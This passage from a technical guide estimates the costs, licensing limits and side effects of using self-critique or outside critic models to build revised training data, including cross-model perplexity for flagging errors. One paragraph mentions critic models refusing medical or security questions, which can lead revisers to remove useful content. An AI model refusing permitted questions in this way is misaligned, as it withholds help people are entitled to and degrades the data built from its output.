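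Longer critiques can raise these costs considerably. RefCritic's output grew to about 3,500 tokens per critique during training, and providers normally charge for a model's reasoning as output. At that length, Fable 5.2 would cost $14,560 at the standard rate and Ministral $84.

The budget also leaves out the critic's instructions. A 1,000-token set of principles adds 100 million tokens of input, or $800 with Fable 5.2. But the principles are the same in every request, so the provider can process them once and reuse the result. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists a price of $0.20 per million reused tokens, which reduces the $800 to about $20.

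### Memory and stored computation

A developer who runs the models on rented hardware needs enough memory for the critic as well as the generator. At two bytes per parameter, a 14-billion-parameter critic takes up 28 GB. To avoid holding both models in memory at once, the developer can generate all the answers first, then load the critic, then reload the generator to revise. This doesn't work for on-policy training, because the critic has to comment on new answers throughout the run. At DigitalOcean's rate of $4.41 an hour, keeping the critic on an Nvidia H100, a GPU with 80 GB of memory, costs about $106 a day.

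A model that continues its own conversation can also reuse the computation stored for the earlier text. That computation works only with the same weights, so Anthropic's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching* warns that switching models makes the next turn slow because there is nothing to reuse.

The loss is smaller than one might expect. Suppose Fable 5.2 writes, criticises and revises the answers in one conversation. Anthropic's service stores requests but not replies, and for this model it stores nothing shorter than 512 tokens. The 200-token request is therefore not stored, and the critic reads everything at full price. Storing the 700 tokens at this point raises the price of reading them by 25%, to $700 for the whole dataset, and the reviser can then read them for $14. With an outside critic at the same rates, reading those tokens costs $560 for the critic and another $560 for the reviser.

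Self-critique therefore saves $406 ($714 against $1,120). But running both steps as batch jobs, with no reuse, costs $560 whichever model is the critic. The $406 saving also depends on staying in one conversation, so a developer who moves self-critique to a fresh session may lose it.

### Training a critic

A trained critic needs many trial critiques before it writes any that enter the dataset. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues used 6,000 requests, with four critiques and four trial revisions for each. The table shows estimates of how much text one pass over these requests involves, using the token lengths from the budget and assuming 200 tokens per judgement.

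| Step | Texts | Tokens read | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 6,000 | 1.2 million | 3.0 million |
| Critiques | 24,000 | 16.8 million | 7.2 million |
| Trial revisions | 24,000 | 24.0 million | 12.0 million |
| Judgements | 24,000 | 36.0 million | 4.8 million |

The total of 105 million tokens is about what it takes to criticise 100,000 answers once. At DigitalOcean's rates, Ministral could produce the answers, critiques and revisions for $13, and GPT-OSS 120B could judge them for $7. The real study probably used several times as much text, because creative writing and research reports are much longer than 500 tokens.

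A more expensive judge might not be worth the money. When Kim, Khalifa and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 score the critiques and revisions for 200 requests, it chose the same best candidate as GPT-OSS 120B for 89.5% of them. Using Opus for all 24,000 judgements would cost about $300. On tasks with known answers, a program can replace the judge, but the generator still has to write the trial revisions.

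Updating a critic's weights takes more memory than running it. A common method needs about 16 bytes per parameter, or 128 GB for an 8B critic, which is more than one H100 holds. DigitalOcean rents eight H100s for $30.32 an hour, or $728 a day. Most teams will probably spend more than that on the time of the people who design and test the reward.

Training a critic may also leave it less useful than a model the developer could have used as is. On one part of HelloBench, a test of long-form writing, the student scored 50.93 with critiques from the untrained 120B model and 45.14 with critiques from the 8B critic that Kim, Khalifa and colleagues had rewarded for better revisions. These scores vary by about two points between repeated sets of answers, so the drop is probably real. With critiques from the TAIScore critic, the student scored 53.78.

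A critic trained for one generator may need retraining for the next. Retraining doesn't necessarily take more requests, as the three-round version used 2,000 per round, or 6,000 in all. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026), which concerns agents, updates the critic and the generator together throughout training, so the developer has to train both models at once.

### Permission to use the output

In 2025, OpenAI's business terms barred customers from using output to develop models that compete with its products, except when fine-tuning OpenAI's own models or building classifiers and similar tools that the customer doesn't distribute. Anthropic's commercial terms barred customers, without its approval, from using its services to build a competing product, including by training competing AI models. Companies change these terms, so a developer should check the current text before collecting data.

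Terms that restrict using a closed model's output to develop a competitor can cover critiques even if the student never trains on their text. The generator writes every word of the revision, but the developer has still used the closed model's output to develop the student. A restriction on using the *service* to build a competitor is broader still. The same problem arises if a closed model only scores a trained critic's work. A company building a general assistant would be unwise to assume that critiques are exempt without written permission. A narrow tool for internal use is a much easier case, because it may not compete with anything the provider sells.

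Open-weight models come with licences that differ on this point:

| Licence | Examples | Training another model on the output |
|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 | Qwen3, GPT-OSS, Ministral 3 | No restriction |
| MIT | DeepSeek-R1 | No restriction; DeepSeek expressly allows distillation |
| Llama 3 | Llama 3 8B and 70B | Only to improve Llama 3 or models derived from it |
| Llama 3.1 and 3.3 | Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B | Allowed, but the name of a distributed model must begin with "Llama" |

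A developer who used Llama 3.1 to criticise a Qwen model's answers, trained the Qwen model with those critiques and then released it would apparently have to put "Llama" at the start of its name. Self-critique with a model under Apache 2.0 or MIT avoids these licensing questions. So does a critic trained from a copy of that model, provided no restricted model is used to compute the critic's rewards.

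### What else enters the data

An outside critic also makes mistakes that the generator would not have made. Some of Song's outside reviewers denied that real features existed, and GPT-5 mini had trouble accepting base-nine arithmetic. If a critic wrongly objects to 5% of sound answers and the reviser accepts half of those objections, 2,500 of every 100,000 sound answers end up damaged.

A self-critic also raises false alarms, and nobody has shown that it raises fewer than a separate critic. But if it shares weights or ancestry with the student, its false alarms are likely to reflect mostly errors the student already makes, while those of a separate critic can teach the student new ones. This is an inference rather than an experimental result.

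The same reasoning applies to the critic's stylistic preferences. Suppose a critic asks for headings in 80% of its critiques and the reviser follows 90% of those requests. New headings will appear in 72% of the revised answers, and the student will probably learn to use them everywhere, whether or not readers want them. Preference training could strengthen the effect, because headings would be one of the most consistent differences between the first answers and the revisions. The main training comparisons report accuracy or overall quality, which would not reveal this change. A developer can easily check for it by counting headings, hedges, apologies and refusals before and after revision.

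Developers should check critiques for refusals, because if a critic declines to discuss a medical or security question, the reviser may treat the refusal as advice and remove useful content. A closed service can also change which model acts as the critic with little change to the developer's code. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, safeguards send many queries about biology and cybersecurity to less capable models, though developers who use the service from their own programs have to set up this fallback themselves. A dataset with many such requests could contain critiques from several models, so the developer should record which model wrote each one. Anthropic also keeps Fable requests and responses for 30 days by default, which matters if the dataset includes private conversations.

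Finally, a developer may pay for advice that the generator can't use. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues found that some revisers followed a larger critic's advice less closely than a smaller critic's. A trial on a few hundred examples would reveal this problem before the developer pays for critiques of the other 99,000 or so.

### Spending less

The cheapest change is to have the same model criticise the answer in a fresh session, which requires no second model or new licence. Song's experiment gives some reason to prefer this to another review in the same session, but a fresh session can't supply knowledge that the model lacks.

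A developer can also use the outside critic on only a random sample of answers. With Fable 5.2, 1,000 critiques cost about $18. If the self-critic misses a fault that the outside critic finds in 10% of answers, the sample will contain about 100 cases, enough to reveal a pattern. The developer can then add a specific instruction to the self-critique prompt, such as one to check whether a suggested form would be false. Rare faults are harder to find this way. If a fault affects one answer in a thousand, the sample has a 37% chance of containing no cases.

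A third option is to send the outside critic only the answers most likely to be wrong. The generator's own uncertainty doesn't identify these reliably, because a model can assign high probability to a wrong answer. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, instead measure how unlikely the answer is under a second model. In their example, Llama 3 8B wrongly gives 1942 as the year the United States entered the Second World War. Qwen2.5 7B, given the question and answer, assigns the token "1942" a low probability.

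The second model writes nothing. It processes the text once, which yields a probability for each token of the answer, and the method combines them into a score called cross-model perplexity (CMP):

$$\text{CMP} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_v(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t})\right)$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the answer and $p_v$ is the second model's probability for each token. If a two-token answer gets probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, the score is 2. If the second token gets 0.02 instead, the score rises to 10. A related score, cross-model entropy (CME), ignores which token the generator chose and measures how uncertain the second model was at each position.

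Gorbett and Jana tested pairs drawn from seven models with up to 8 billion parameters. They report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one, where guessing gives 0.5. The table averages results over the pairs in which the second model was more than 5 percentage points more accurate than the generator.

| Signal from the second model | MMLU (knowledge) | TriviaQA with a source text | TriviaQA without one | GSM8K (mathematics) |
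|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked directly whether the answer is right | 0.518 | 0.510 | 0.526 | 0.603 |
| Uncertainty (CME) | 0.628 | 0.759 | 0.737 | 0.621 |
| Surprise (CMP) | 0.749 | 0.679 | 0.761 | 0.623 |
| Answers the question itself, then compares | 0.756 | 0.782 | 0.789 | 0.898 |

The direct question did badly partly because the second model had no room to reason. The method takes only its probability of replying "Yes".

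On MMLU, CMP averaged 0.727 across all pairs, compared with 0.595 for the generator's own entropy. The advantage was smaller in mathematics (0.623 against 0.584). On TriviaQA without a source text, the generator's entropy did slightly better than CMP (0.779 against 0.750).

Suppose 30% of the answers are wrong and the scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width. A developer who sends the most doubtful fifth to the outside critic would then catch about 38% of the wrong answers if CMP performs at its MMLU average, 29% at its GSM8K average, and 20% if the fifth were chosen at random. With Fable 5.2 as the critic, sending only a fifth of the answers reduces the bill from $1,760 to $352, plus about $14 for a small model to read them all. But the outside critic would still miss more than 60% of the wrong answers because it would not see them, so the developer would probably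 want to use self-critique on the remaining answers.

The $14 figure applies only if the service reports probabilities for text the model did not write. Many services don't, and the developer would then have to run the second model directly. Having the second model answer the questions itself takes far more computation, but for small models the difference in price is currently small. Together AI's *Available models* lists Qwen3.5 9B at $0.17 per million input tokens and $0.25 per million output tokens. At those prices, reading the 100,000 answers would cost $11.90, and writing new ones of the same length would cost $15.90. For mathematics, the new answers are clearly the better value. Two essays can't be compared so simply, so CMP might be more useful there.

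It is unknown whether the method works on essays. The longest answers Gorbett and Jana tested were short mathematical solutions, where most of the signal came from the final number. In a 500-token essay, one false date may barely change the average, and the second model may assign low probability to a phrase rather than an error. Gorbett and Jana suggest using the method to filter training data, but they do not train a student on the filtered data in their main experiments.

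The experiments also did not include a second model weaker than the generator. On MMLU, how much stronger the second model was made no clear difference, and some of the best results came from models of similar size from different families. On TriviaQA, a stronger second model helped, and CMP scored 0.42, worse than guessing, for one pair with almost equal accuracy.

The method also fails when both models share a misconception, because the second model also rates the wrong answer as likely. A developer can guard against this by reserving part of the budget for answers that the signal did not mark. For example, the outside critic might read the 18,000 most doubtful answers and 2,000 chosen at random from the rest, instead of the 20,000 most doubtful.
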